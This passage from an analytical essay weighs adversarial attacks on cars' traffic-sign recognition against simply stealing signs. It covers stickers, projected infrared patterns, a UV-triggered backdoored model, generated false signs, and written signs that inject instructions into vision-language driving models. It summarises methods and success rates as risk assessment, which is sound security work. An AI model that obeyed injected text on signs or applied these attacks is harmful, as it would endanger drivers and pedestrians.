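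The colour penalty applied only when the band's average colour differed from its surroundings by more than 12 units. On the scale the researchers cite, people can clearly notice a difference of 10 or more, so the program could produce a visible band without any penalty for its average colour.

The researchers measured stealth with formulas that compare the altered picture with the original. On one of these, structural similarity, identical pictures score 1. The edge pattern scored 0.929, well above two of the three older attacks in the comparison. But the third, a small square patch on the sign, scored 0.959, even though the researchers describe such patches as conspicuous. The square covered only about 3.5% of the picture and left the rest unchanged, which is enough for a high score. A driver could easily notice a patch that scores well on this measure. The researchers left tests with human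 observers to future work.

For the physical test, the researchers printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and from 15 degrees to either side. They chose the patterns that had transferred best between models in earlier tests. These patterns fooled the classifier used to compute them in 78.3% of cases and three other classifiers in 43.3%, 46.7% and 51.7%. All four classifiers read the unaltered prints correctly.

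These small prints are a weak test of road conditions. A sheet of A4 is 21 centimetres wide, so a print seen from 1.5 metres looks as large as a 75-centimetre stop sign seen from about 5 metres. A car travelling at 30 mph would have to start braking much further away than that. The success rate fell with distance in the paper test, and a narrow band would be harder for a camera to resolve from further away. The researchers also cropped the photographs before classification, so no detector had to find the sign.

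In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues used near-infrared light instead of a sticker, as Kühr and colleagues later did. Zimmer's team projected a pattern onto signs with a lamp, and their equipment cost less than $50.

The team drove a camera past the signs, starting 30 metres away, and measured the share of frames in which research models made the error the tampering was meant to cause.

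| Intended error | At 10 km/h | At 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a stop sign as a speed limit | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Failing to detect a sign | 79.8% | 85.7% |

These are per-frame rates at low speeds, and the team did not test a production car. The outdoor tests were run at about 1,000 lux, roughly the light of an overcast day. Direct sunlight is tens of times brighter, and in the team's digital tests, the attack became less effective as the surrounding light increased.

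Zimmer and colleagues inferred from the wavelength that people would not see the pattern, and they did not test this on observers. The inference is reasonable, but the attack also needs a lamp within a few metres of the sign. The researchers consider the device small enough to hide, though a passer-by or a road crew could still find it. The device must also stay powered and aligned with the sign, whereas a sticker needs no upkeep.

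The attack also works only on cars whose cameras lack an infrared filter. Zimmer and colleagues argue that many cars lack one because a filter weakens the camera in poor light. They reported their findings to Mercedes, Mobileye and Tesla.

### What drivers notice

Surveys have mostly asked whether people can still read an altered sign, not whether they notice the alteration. Garcia, Mishler and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers’ Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems*, showed 205 students a clean stop sign and a visibly altered one. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' average agreement that the picture showed a stop sign was 4.96 for the clean sign and 4.92 for the altered one.

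A later survey by Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*, asked 166 people with driving licences how well they and an AI system could recognize original and visibly altered signs of 11 types. The combined ratings averaged 6.16 out of 7 for the original signs and 6.15 for the altered ones. These surveys confirm that people can read such signs, which is why the tampering doesn't mislead human drivers, but a readable sign can still look odd.

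Both surveys also found that people expected AI to handle the tampering. On average, the students rated the AI 4.15 out of 5 for reading the altered stop sign, although the researchers had chosen an attack designed to make it fail. Someone who sees stickers on a sign but assumes every car can still read it has little reason to call the road agency.

People are much less likely to notice an altered sign when nobody directs their attention to it. In *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023) surveyed 100 American car owners online. The participants distinguished altered stop signs from clean ones when rating still pictures. Fifty-seven of them then watched an 11-second video of a simulated car approaching an altered stop sign and described what had happened. Only three explicitly mentioned that something was wrong with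 the sign.

The result of three in 57, about 5%, probably understates how many viewers noticed the alteration. The researchers asked them what had happened in the video, not whether the sign looked unusual, so some may have seen the marks but thought them unimportant. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the sign's size and angle in the video may have made the marks hard to see.

The most realistic evidence comes from a driving simulator. For the master's thesis *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks*, Aliebrahimi (2022) had 20 drivers supervise a simulated car that steered and kept its speed by itself. On one of four drives, the car ignored a stop sign with stickers modelled on those of Eykholt and colleagues. The drivers did not know the study was about attacks.

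Fifteen of the 20 drivers reported a physical change to the stop sign. This appears to be the closest anyone has come to testing Eykholt and colleagues' assumption that people would see their stickers but dismiss them as graffiti. The result supports the assumption that people see the stickers, but Aliebrahimi did not ask what the drivers thought they were or whether they would have reported them.

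The 75% figure is probably too high for ordinary driving. Aliebrahimi asked about the sign in a multiple-choice question that listed "physical change of stop sign" as one of four answers, so some drivers may have recognized or guessed the right answer. Each driver also went through three other attacks, such as a flashing light and an instrument panel that kept going dark, and answered questions after every drive, so anyone who met the altered sign on a later drive had reason to look for something strange. Even so, drivers noticed the sign less often than the other attacks, each of which 19 of the 20 drivers reported.

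Half of the drivers stopped the car at the altered sign, including seven of the 15 who had noticed the change and three of the five who had not. This small sample provides no evidence that seeing the stickers made drivers more likely to intervene. The study also had no comparison drive in which the car ignored a clean stop sign, so it is unclear whether the stickers affected the drivers' reactions at all.

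Tests with other objects suggest that people tolerate tampering if it resembles something familiar. In the user study for *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), most drivers did not expect dirty-looking patches on the road to be a problem for a lane-keeping system. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants mistook a similar patch for ice. By contrast, 80% of the participants in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) would have taken over the car when they saw a physical patch meant to fool its cruise control. People's reactions evidently depend heavily on how an attack looks, so a result for one design is a poor guide to another.

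Researchers could measure whether people notice tampering unprompted better than the sign studies have. In *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), 60 people watched driving videos and pressed a key whenever something seemed abnormal. They believed the study was about weather, and the researchers excluded anyone who had guessed its purpose. The same method would work for stop signs, particularly if some videos showed ordinary graffiti for comparison. A newer simulator study, *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems* by Li, Gao and colleagues, tests whether explanations from the car help drivers recognize attacks. Its preliminary results suggest that the benefit depends on the type of attack.

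All of these studies tested drivers or online volunteers, not road crews or police officers, who know what ordinary damage looks like and can have a sticker removed. Their judgement probably affects how long a sticker stays up more than that of a driver who passes it in a few seconds.

### Who is in danger

If a stop sign is missing, anyone who doesn't know the junction and has no map showing the sign may fail to stop, whereas a sticker affects only cars whose software it fools. The sticker's narrower effect lowers the total harm but lets an attacker target automated cars, or perhaps one manufacturer's cars.

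An example with invented numbers shows what the attacker gains. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass the junction in a day, including 30 cars of the make the attacker wants to harm, which rely entirely on their cameras to find stop signs. If the sign is missing, all 30 fail to register it, and so do 5% of the other drivers. Suppose a sticker instead fools the targeted make nine times out of ten and no other vehicle.

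| Method | Targeted cars affected | Other vehicles affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the sign | 30 | 49 | 79 |
| Adversarial sticker | 27 | 0 | 27 |

Removing a stop sign affects the targeted cars at least as much as a sticker does, because a camera can't read a missing sign. The main difference is that the sticker leaves other drivers unaffected. A sticker could be worse for the targeted cars if it stayed up longer than a missing sign went unreplaced, or if it made them misread the stop sign as a speed limit sign.

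An attacker with a grievance against automated cars but not against the public would want to spare other drivers. Sparing them could also help an attacker who wants a manufacturer blamed. A missing sign is an obvious explanation for a crash, but if one make of car repeatedly drives past a sign that everyone else can see, the car looks defective, at least until somebody examines the sign.

Targeting a single manufacturer's cars is harder than targeting automated cars in general. Zimmer and colleagues mention it as a possible goal, but they did not try to fool one system while sparing the others. Their patterns computed on one small classifier also fooled three larger ones in about 58% to 75% of cases, and their hiding attacks carried over between two detectors about 93% of the time. Researchers count such transfer as a success, and it helps an attacker who wants as many victims as possible,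 but it makes a selective attack harder.

Production cars seem to differ more from one another. In the road test by Wang and colleagues, two of the six stop-sign designs fooled one car and none fooled the other. A sticker can therefore affect one model and not another, but the researchers learned which only by driving both cars past the signs. An attacker targeting only one make would have to test the sticker on other makes too, to confirm that it doesn't affect them.

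Brand may also be a poor guide to which cars are affected. McAfee's tape fooled two older Teslas but apparently not a newer vehicle with the same supplier's latest camera. A sticker affects cars with a particular combination of camera and software, which may include several brands or only some model years of one. An infrared pattern can affect only cars whose cameras record infrared light. A software update could quickly change which cars are affected.

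### Choosing the moment or the car

A sticker can't be used to single out one of two cars that run the same software. It affects every vulnerable car that passes, day and night, for as long as it works. An attacker who wants to strike at a particular moment needs something that can be switched on and off.

The infrared lamp could in principle single out a car, but somebody would have to recognize that car as it approached and turn on the lamp early enough to affect its braking. Any other vulnerable car approaching at the same time would record the pattern too.

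Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FIGhost*, proposed another switchable method, which uses fluorescent ink that is invisible in normal light and glows under an ultraviolet lamp. They designed the glowing mark to resemble common graffiti. However, the mark works only on a model secretly trained to respond to it. The attacker must control that training, get a manufacturer to adopt the sabotaged model, prepare the sign in advance and then shine the lamp on it. An attacker with that much influence over a car's software would have little need to tamper with a road sign.

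There are much simpler ways to harm a particular car. An attacker can damage its tyres or cover its cameras while it is parked, and another driver can force it to swerve or brake on the road. None of this requires knowledge of the car's sign reader. Making the car miss a stop sign is also an unreliable way to hurt its occupants, because there is no collision unless another road user is crossing at the same moment. The main attraction of the light-based methods is that the attacker never touches the car and can remove the lamp afterwards.

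### Does a longer life make up for fewer victims?

A sticker that looks harmless may go unnoticed for longer than a missing sign, but each car it fools gives someone another chance to discover it. The driver may report that the car ignored a stop sign, or another road user may complain. The operator of a driverless fleet could also find that several of its cars had missed a sign that appears on its map.

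People inside the car may not recognize the error, though. Zhang and colleagues showed 57 people a video of a car overshooting a stop sign, and 54 of them wrote that the car or its AI had stopped there. The researchers suggest that viewers missed the violation because human drivers often overshoot stop signs. A driver who does notice may blame the car and not inspect the sign.

A short formula shows how exposure limits the number of victims. Let *v* be the number of cars that the sticker fools each day, *r* the daily chance that a passer-by's report leads to its removal, and *e* the chance that any one error does so. As long as these chances are small and stay constant, the average number of cars affected before the sticker comes down is roughly

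affected cars = *v* / (*r* + *e* × *v*)

In the earlier example, removing the stop sign affected 50 vehicles before a crew replaced it a day later, while a sticker fooled two cars a day. Suppose one error in 50 leads somebody to inspect the sign.

| Cars fooled per day | Daily chance of removal after a passer-by's report | Average life | Cars affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 7 days | 14 |
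| 2 | 0 | 25 days | 50 |
| 20 | 10% | 2 days | 40 |
| 20 | 0 | 2.5 days | 50 |

With these numbers, even a sticker that no passer-by ever reports affects no more vehicles than removing the sign. The limit on affected vehicles is 1/*e*, so it depends only on how often an error leads somebody to the sign. Fooling more cars doesn't raise the limit, because the errors expose the sticker sooner. If only one error in 1,000 led somebody to the sign, the sticker could affect 1,000 cars, though at two a day this would take well over a year.

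Nobody has published an estimate of *e*, and it probably varies widely between types of car. The owner of a private car may dismiss a single missed sign as a glitch, and other owners of the same model may never hear about it. A driverless fleet passes the same junctions repeatedly, and its operator can compare its cars' recordings. The attacker could reduce the risk of discovery by switching on a lamp only occasionally, but would then fool fewer cars.

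## Can one design be used in many places, even where no sign stands?

An attacker with a working sticker design can print any number of copies and affect more than one junction, but someone has to put up each copy in person.

### Copying a design and placing it

The effort per sign has two parts:

effort per sign = design effort / number of signs + effort per visit

Suppose an attacker needs 200 hours to design and test a sticker, and one hour to visit each junction and either put up a sticker or take down the sign. The sticker attack then takes 21 hours per sign at ten junctions and two hours per sign at 200. Removal always takes one hour per sign, so reusing the design narrows the gap but never makes the sticker attack faster than removal.

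Published designs make copying matter more because one person can design a sticker and others can put it up. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, a November 2025 study, announced plans to release its code and all its images. Its method, DiffSign, makes pictures that software mistakes for traffic signs, and an imitator could print one without any design work.

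The team also calls such attacks more scalable because an attacker can put the picture on a billboard, a vehicle or a T-shirt. A van with the picture printed on its rear door would pass new cars all day, without anyone having to visit a junction. This works only for appearing attacks, and the van could carry an ordinary picture of a stop sign instead.

### When one design could fool a fleet

If a stop sign is missing, some human drivers will remember it or notice the crossing road, while others will drive through. Cars that run the same software differ much less from one another. A pattern that fools one car's network could fool nearly the whole fleet if the cars run the same version of the software and their cameras produce similar images.

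Even then, a hiding sticker affects no more of the fleet at any one junction than removing the sign would. Using the sticker at 100 junctions has 100 times the effect of using it at one, but the same is true of removing signs.

Older patterns transferred too poorly between detectors to threaten several fleets at once. The DiffSign team tested a pattern by Zhao and colleagues that is meant to make a detector report a stop sign where there is none. They added it digitally to street scenes and other photographs and ran eight research detectors on them. The pattern succeeded in 98.6% of cases on the detector used to compute it, in 20.4% on one other, and in less than 7% on each of the other six. DiffSign's success rates ranged from 42% to 100% and averaged 82.7%. The team does not know why its pictures transfer so well. The detectors had probably all learned to recognize stop signs from the same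 public collection of photographs, which would make transfer between them easier than transfer to a carmaker's private system.

Conditions also differ from site to site, which can affect how well a design works. Outdoors, the detector used to compute DiffSign's false stop sign detected a stop sign in 85.4% of frames on a sunny day, 74.7% on a cloudy day and 47.8% at night. The rate for a false 5 km/h limit sign was at least 96.6% in all three conditions.

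### What a software update can do

A road crew has to replace stolen signs one at a time. But a manufacturer that learns of a sticker can change the software in all its cars, which disables every copy of the sticker at once, including those nobody has found.

Suppose an attacker puts up 100 stickers, each of which fools two cars a day, and on average one error in 50 leads someone to find and remove the sticker responsible. The stickers would fool about 5,000 cars in total, the same number of vehicles that removing 100 signs would affect under the numbers used earlier.

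| Update reaches all cars after | Cars affected by 100 stickers |
|---|---|
| 7 days | about 1,200 |
| 30 days | about 3,500 |
| 90 days | about 4,900 |
| Never | 5,000 |

Using many copies also makes early discovery more likely. In this example, people find about four stickers on the first day. But discovery helps only if the carmaker hears about at least one of them, and a road crew that peels off what looks like graffiti will probably not report it to the carmaker.

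The fix must also leave the car able to read real signs. DiffSign tested several published defences against its own attack. NutNet reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of real signs. NAPGuard preserved 97% of real detections, but the attack still succeeded 83% of the time. These are general filters, and training a network to ignore one known picture should be easier. The attacker could respond by using DiffSign to compute a new design in 27 minutes on a professional graphics card, but would have to test it on a car again.

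Some cars receive updates only at a workshop, and manufacturers eventually stop supporting old models. A design could keep working on those cars for years.

### False signs made from pictures

The idea of putting a false sign where none stands is almost as old as the sticker experiments. In *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) altered logos and blank round signs so that a research classifier labeled them as traffic signs. They printed the altered images as posters and drove past them at about 10 mph. The classifier gave the intended label in 57% of the frames where the system detected a logo, and in 95% for the round signs. It usually gave unaltered logos low-confidence, changing labels, which a car could reject as mistakes.

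Image generators later made such patterns look less like noise. *MAGIC* (2024) describes an earlier method in which researchers asked a generator for a stop sign missing one or more of its usual features (shape, colour, text or pattern). Detectors often still identified the result as a stop sign. The *MAGIC* researchers ran into practical obstacles when they tried to use these pictures in the real world.

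DiffSign adds a detector that scores each generated picture as a traffic sign, and the program adjusts the picture to raise that score. A separate measure keeps the picture close to a written description, such as a ghost in place of the word "STOP". Without the detector's score, success in digital tests fell from 82.2% to 0.9%. Almost all of DiffSign's success in these tests therefore depends on computation, whereas McAfee's tape fooled a car without any.

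The DiffSign team then tested printed signs on two production cars from leading brands. One car could not detect stop signs, so the team used a 5 km/h speed limit on that car and a children-crossing warning on the other. The team reported no stop-sign test on either car. The researchers drove past each sign ten times on a sunny afternoon, with the sign either in front of the car or off to the side. Between runs they moved the car away and made sure it no longer had the sign in memory. A researcher in the back seat watched the displays, and the false sign appeared in 97% of runs.

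This is much stronger evidence of transfer to production cars than the earlier hiding tests by some of the same researchers, in which two of 30 combinations succeeded. But the team counted only what the car displayed, not whether it slowed down. A false children-crossing sign may only produce a warning symbol. A false 5 km/h limit would be dangerous on a fast road if the car adjusted its speed automatically, as the older Tesla McAfee tested did under certain settings.

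The evidence that a false stop sign can make a car stop comes from a simulator. The car stopped for DiffSign's picture in all ten runs, from different starting positions, and never stopped for any of three older patterns. The team attributes the difference mainly to detection range. In a separate outdoor comparison, a detector recognized DiffSign's picture from as far as 30 metres but Zhao's pattern from only about 15. At that shorter distance, a car may have too little time to react.

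The team also argues that DiffSign would succeed every time, even at night, against a car with sign memory, but the team tested the production cars only in daylight.

### What people see

The team showed images to 121 participants to find out whether people recognize the pictures as signs. They asked participants whether each image contained a real sign of the given type and whether the image was likely to appear in daily life.

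| Image | Saw a real sign | Thought it likely in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign | 90% | not reported |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% |
| Zhao and colleagues' pattern | 21% | 12% |
| Earlier generated picture without "STOP" | 26% | 18% |
| Earlier generated picture with "STOP" | 68% | 63% |

DiffSign was no less likely than Zhao's pattern to be taken for a real sign. Its advantage is that it looks more like something people might see on a street, although most participants still thought they would be unlikely to see it there.

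The first question probably understates how much the pictures resemble signs. Someone who sees a red octagon with a ghost on it may answer that it is not a real stop sign but still recognize that it imitates one. Participants also judged the images in a survey, while a driver has less time to look and might miss the picture or brake for it.

In another test, with 100 participants, the team removed one feature at a time from the description of the sign and computed new pictures.

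| Feature removed | People who recognized a stop sign | Detector's success rate for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 19% | 82% |
| Colour | 28% | 69% |
| Shape | 35% | 62% |
| Pattern | 37% | 71% |
| All four | 16% | 54% |

People relied most on the word on the sign, while the detector relied more on shape and colour. An attacker can exploit this difference with a picture that keeps a sign's outline but omits the text. The team suggests training detectors to rely more on the word, which would force an attacker to include it and so reveal the picture to people.

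### What the disguise adds

A stolen or printed stop sign also makes cars respond, so DiffSign's contribution is the disguise. Most people will recognize a stolen stop sign in the middle of a main road at once, and some will report it. They may ignore a picture of a panda or a ghost for longer. The driver behind can also see an ordinary false stop sign, and so has some reason to expect the car in front to brake. That driver has no such warning if only the car's software detects a sign. A disguised sign could therefore be more dangerous for each car that stops, even though fewer vehicles stop for it.

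However, an attacker may have a simpler disguise, such as an advertisement containing an ordinary picture of a stop sign, which people would recognize but not obey. If cars brake for that too, the attacker gains little from computing a pattern. The DiffSign team did not report comparing the two on the production cars.

The team lists "legal plausibility" among the advantages of its pictures, arguing that ordinary urban images "do not violate traffic regulations". It cites no law for this. The disguise makes a false sign less likely to attract attention, but California's rule against imitation signs might still apply to a picture made to stop cars. One in five participants mistook the pictures for real signs, which would help a prosecutor. An attacker who pastes a poster on someone else's wall may also break rules unrelated to traffic. The claim is more convincing for a T-shirt or the attacker's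 own van, unless somebody gets hurt and the police find the program that computed the picture.

### Signs that give written orders

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and outputs text. Such a model can read any writing in view and may treat it as an instruction, so an attacker could misdirect the car with a sentence that anyone can read.

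Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this on DriveLM, a driving system that asks a model questions about six camera views and then chooses an action. They ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL. They also printed signs and showed them to a small robotic vehicle that should have stopped for an obstacle. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

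| Test | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, written sign | InternVL, no attack | InternVL, written sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street pictures not used in the design | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign to the side | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

InternVL often gave the dangerous answer without any attack, so the signs added much less to its errors than the success rates suggest. GPT-4o's errors came almost entirely from the signs. In one case, it noted a possible collision but still told the vehicle to move forward because the sign suggested this was safe. In another, a written sign made GPT-4o recommend a left turn at a real stop sign it had previously obeyed. This second example is a single picture, so it gives no success rate.

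In the same study, which tested a drone choosing a rooftop to land on, a sign designed for a single view succeeded in 84% of cases on that view and 48% on new scenes. A sign designed for many views at once succeeded in 73% of cases on the original scenes and 71% on new ones. An attacker can therefore use one design that works at most sites, with a slightly lower success rate at each than a sign designed for that site would have.

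Most of the effect did not depend on optimizing how the sign looked. When Burbano and colleagues tried to make DriveLM drive on, plain black-and-white signs worked 66% of the time with GPT-4o, and signs whose wording and colours a program had optimized together worked 84% of the time. With InternVL the figures were 51% and 55%. Even for the plain signs, a second language model had proposed the phrases and revised them in response to the target's answers. Some obvious wording failed on plain signs, including one that DriveLM ignored while pedestrians were crossing, though it followed the same word after the colours changed.

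An attacker may not even need to query the target. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose their text in advance, without access to the target system or its users' questions. They report success rates of up to 98% across ten models, and over 80% on a small ground vehicle with a camera.

In other tests, models followed misleading text much less often. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, added plain misleading text to pictures and gave the models a conflicting instruction from the user. In their tabulated results for seven models, the misleading text prevailed in at most 11.5% of cases. The tasks did not involve driving, and the text was small and in a corner, which may explain part of the difference. Their driving evidence consists of single examples with edited street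 pictures. In one, the system followed a billboard's instruction to turn right, and in another it drove on past a "Road Closed" sign. A system that ignored all writing would avoid the first error but make the second more often.

Computed patterns worked less well than words on other models. Chang and colleagues computed faint noise that succeeded in about 94% of cases on the model they used to create it, but in at most 14% on InternVL and about 1% on GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues tried a conventional computed patch in the drone test, using a third model. It succeeded in 10% of cases when it covered 5.5% of the picture, and in 40% when it covered 64%. Different models learn the same written language, so the same sentence can work on several of them.

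None of these studies tested a production car. Ling and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that vision-language models were still too slow for safety-critical driving control. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* said the *CHAI* results did not necessarily endanger existing autonomous vehicles yet. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) says it is unclear how robust driving systems built on these models are to physical attacks. The tested models are older than the best current ones, which may judge written signs differently.

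If cars do come to obey written signs, vandals will have a new and simple way to misdirect them. People can already put up a false detour sign, which misleads human drivers as well. A car that obeys a sentence most drivers would dismiss has a weakness those drivers don't, but an attacker can exploit it with just a marker pen. Only the improvement from optimizing the sign counts towards the risk that computed patterns add. In the *CHAI* driving test, that improvement was 18 percentage points for GPT-4o and about 5 for InternVL.

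## How likely is a crash once a car has missed the sign?

A missed stop sign leads to a crash only if somebody else is crossing the junction at the same moment and neither side avoids the collision. The remaining safeguards depend on how much of the driving the car does.

### Three kinds of car

If a car only displays signs, the driver does the braking. An adversarial sticker removes the stop symbol from the dashboard, but the driver can still read the sign and stop. The sticker causes a missed stop only if the driver relies on the symbol. Wang and colleagues' road test is evidence only of this kind of failure.

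A supervised system brakes for stop signs on its own, so when it misses one, the driver has to notice that the car is not slowing down. At 30 mph, a car that brakes gently (2 metres per second squared) starts about 45 metres before the stop line, while hard braking takes about 15 metres. The driver therefore has about 30 metres, or 2.2 seconds, to notice and press the brake pedal. In Aliebrahimi's simulator, half of the 20 drivers did not stop the car at the altered sign.

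Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is one such system. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into FSD and said it would assess whether drivers had enough time to respond when the system behaved unexpectedly (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

A driverless car that misses the sign can still stop because of a stored map or a line on the road, or because its sensors detect crossing traffic. But if a hedge or building hides a crossing vehicle from the sensors until the car is 10 metres from the junction, the car cannot stop in time from 30 mph.

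Some driverless cars can also ask a person for help, but that person can be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation board, describes a case from January 2026 in Austin, Texas. An empty Waymo stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

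The table compares how each safeguard works against a sticker and against theft.

| Safeguard | Sign with a sticker | Stolen sign |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Can read the sign | Has to recognize the junction without it |
| Stored map | Works if it includes the sign | Works if it includes the sign |
| Stop line on the road | Works if the car responds to it | Works if the car responds to it |
| Detection of crossing traffic | Works if the view is clear | Works if the view is clear |
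| Other road users | Can brake or swerve | Can brake or swerve |

Only the driver is better off with a sticker than with a stolen sign. The other safeguards work equally well against both.

### What a map can and cannot do

A vandal at the roadside cannot change a car's map. If the map includes the stop sign and the car follows the map, the car stops whether somebody has put a sticker on the sign or stolen it. If the map lacks the sign, it doesn't help in either case.

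According to the Tesla manual, the Model S should also stop at a stop line without a sign, and at the end of a T-junction that appears on its map. But on the through road of a T-junction with no traffic control, it proceeds as if it had priority and does not slow down. If a car missed a stop sign there and had no stop line or map entry to correct the error, it might continue at full speed.

An older Tesla manual describes a chime that warns drivers who are about to run a stop sign while the car is steering itself. The chime works only for stop signs on the car's map, so it could warn the driver even if the sign had been stolen.

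Tesla does not explain in these manuals what the car does when its map shows a stop sign but its cameras do not detect one. NHTSA asked Tesla about such conflicts in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), and also asked, for each crash, whether the system's perception had conflicted with the map. Tesla had to answer by January 19, 2026, but does not appear to have published its answer.

Neither the map nor the camera is always right. A car that stops whenever either one shows a stop sign is well protected against hiding attacks. But it will also stop where a road agency has permanently removed a sign, and an appearing attack can still make it stop for a sign that doesn't exist. A car that follows its camera when the two disagree avoids the unnecessary stops at removed signs but loses the map's protection against both stickers and theft.

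Mapping is easier for driverless fleets. NTSB notes that cars at Waymo's level of automation drive only within restricted areas. An operator can therefore record every stop sign there in advance. Waymo's public recall report on school buses, discussed below, does not cover how its cars resolve a conflict between map and camera.

### Failures without an attacker

Automated cars sometimes fail to stop even when nobody has tampered with anything. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD that covers about 2.9 million Teslas. It had 58 reports of traffic violations at the time, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody, and by December it had 80 reports.

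In six of the crashes, a Tesla with FSD engaged entered a junction against a red light and hit another vehicle, and four of these crashes caused injuries. At least some of the cars had first stopped completely, so the problem may not have been a failure to detect the light. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Evidently, a junction can cause repeated errors in one manufacturer's cars even without a sticker on a sign.

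The regulator's summary does not count missed stop signs separately, but there has been at least one fatal case. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, in July 2025. A Model 3 ran a stop sign and hit a car that was turning left, killing that car's 82-year-old driver. Tesla's report to the regulator lists the Model 3's driver assistance as "Verified Engaged".

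That entry means the system was active at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. It does not show that the system was still driving at the junction, or that the car missed the sign. Police were still investigating when Lambert wrote about the case in September 2026. Whatever the cause, neither the driver nor any other safeguard prevented the crash. The regulator's October 2025 summary lists no deaths, so it evidently does not include this crash.

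The best available failure rate for stop signs comes from Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety data for European regulators. Between June and November 2025, Tesla's trained safety drivers supervised FSD on fixed routes in six European cities. They took over in 191 of 2,707 stop-sign tests, or 7%. Only one of the 24 types of test, avoiding bus lanes, had a higher failure rate. Tesla recorded no safety-critical events.

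Drivers also took over to prevent other violations, so not every takeover means the car missed the sign. Tesla chose difficult routes and drove them repeatedly, so a few awkward junctions may account for many of the failures. Tesla also scored the tests itself while seeking approval for the system. Still, at a rate of 7%, a sticker that made half of all such cars fail at one junction would cause about as many failures as seven untouched junctions with the same traffic.

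Driverless cars have had the most trouble with school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars stopped or slowed for buses with flashing lights but sometimes drove on too early, because the software wrongly classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. It said the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions had kept working throughout.

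Better sign recognition would not have helped, because the cars had already recognized the bus. The lack of collisions is also weak evidence about missed stop signs, because a car passing a bus moves slowly and mainly has to avoid people nearby, while a car that misses a stop sign may enter fast crossing traffic.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17, 2025, eight weeks after the first known incident, but the update apparently did not solve the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after the fix. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, and Atlanta schools had recorded six. A manufacturer that learns of an adversarial sticker may likewise need more than one update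 to counter it.

### How often a missed stop ends in a crash

No agency appears to publish how often human drivers crash after missing a stop sign. Police record crashes, but hardly anyone records the drivers who run a stop sign without crashing. The FSD reports have the same problem, because manufacturers must report certain crashes, while a harmless violation appears only if an owner complains or a journalist writes about it. Dividing 14 crashes by 58 reports would therefore greatly overstate the danger of a single violation.

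Many violations go unrecorded, as the incident in Austin illustrates. Five other passenger vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did, and nobody crashed. Investigators know about these vehicles only because they were examining the Waymo.

A simple traffic model gives a rough idea of the risk. Suppose *q* vehicles an hour cross the junction at random times, and a collision is possible if one of them arrives within a critical period of *w* seconds. The chance of such a conflict is

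conflict chance = 1 − e^(−*q* × *w* / 3,600)

With 100 crossing vehicles an hour and a critical period of two seconds, the chance that a missed stop leads to a conflict is about 5.4%. If somebody brakes or swerves in time in 49 of 50 conflicts, about one missed stop in 900 ends in a crash. With 1,000 crossing vehicles an hour, about one in 120 does. The inputs are assumptions, but the estimates show that a missed stop on a quiet road is usually harmless and that the danger rises steeply with traffic.

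### One junction with a stolen or stickered sign

The following example compares the two kinds of tampering at one junction. It favours the attacker by assuming that the sticker lasts ten times as long as a missing sign and, at first, that no car has a useful map.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles that reach the sign | 1,000 a day | Assumption |
| Drivers who fail to stop if the sign is missing | 5% | Assumption |
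| Time until a crew replaces a stolen sign | 1 day | Assumption |
| Time until somebody removes the sticker | 10 days | Assumption |
| Vehicles that act on camera-read stop signs (*s*) | 0.03% | Estimate explained below |
| Share of those that the sticker fools | 50% | One of two production cars, with the best designs |
| Supervising drivers who do not step in | 50% | 10 of 20 drivers in Aliebrahimi's simulator |
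| Missed stops that end in a crash | 0.1% | Assumption close to the traffic model |

Multiplying two shares gives an estimate for *s* of roughly 0.03%, or three vehicles in 10,000. The 2.9 million Teslas in the FSD investigation make up 1% of vehicles in the United States, assuming a round total of about 290 million. Their drivers use FSD only part of the time, and in Tesla's North American data for January to October 2025, it accounted for 82 million of about 2.9 billion miles on local roads, or 2.8%.

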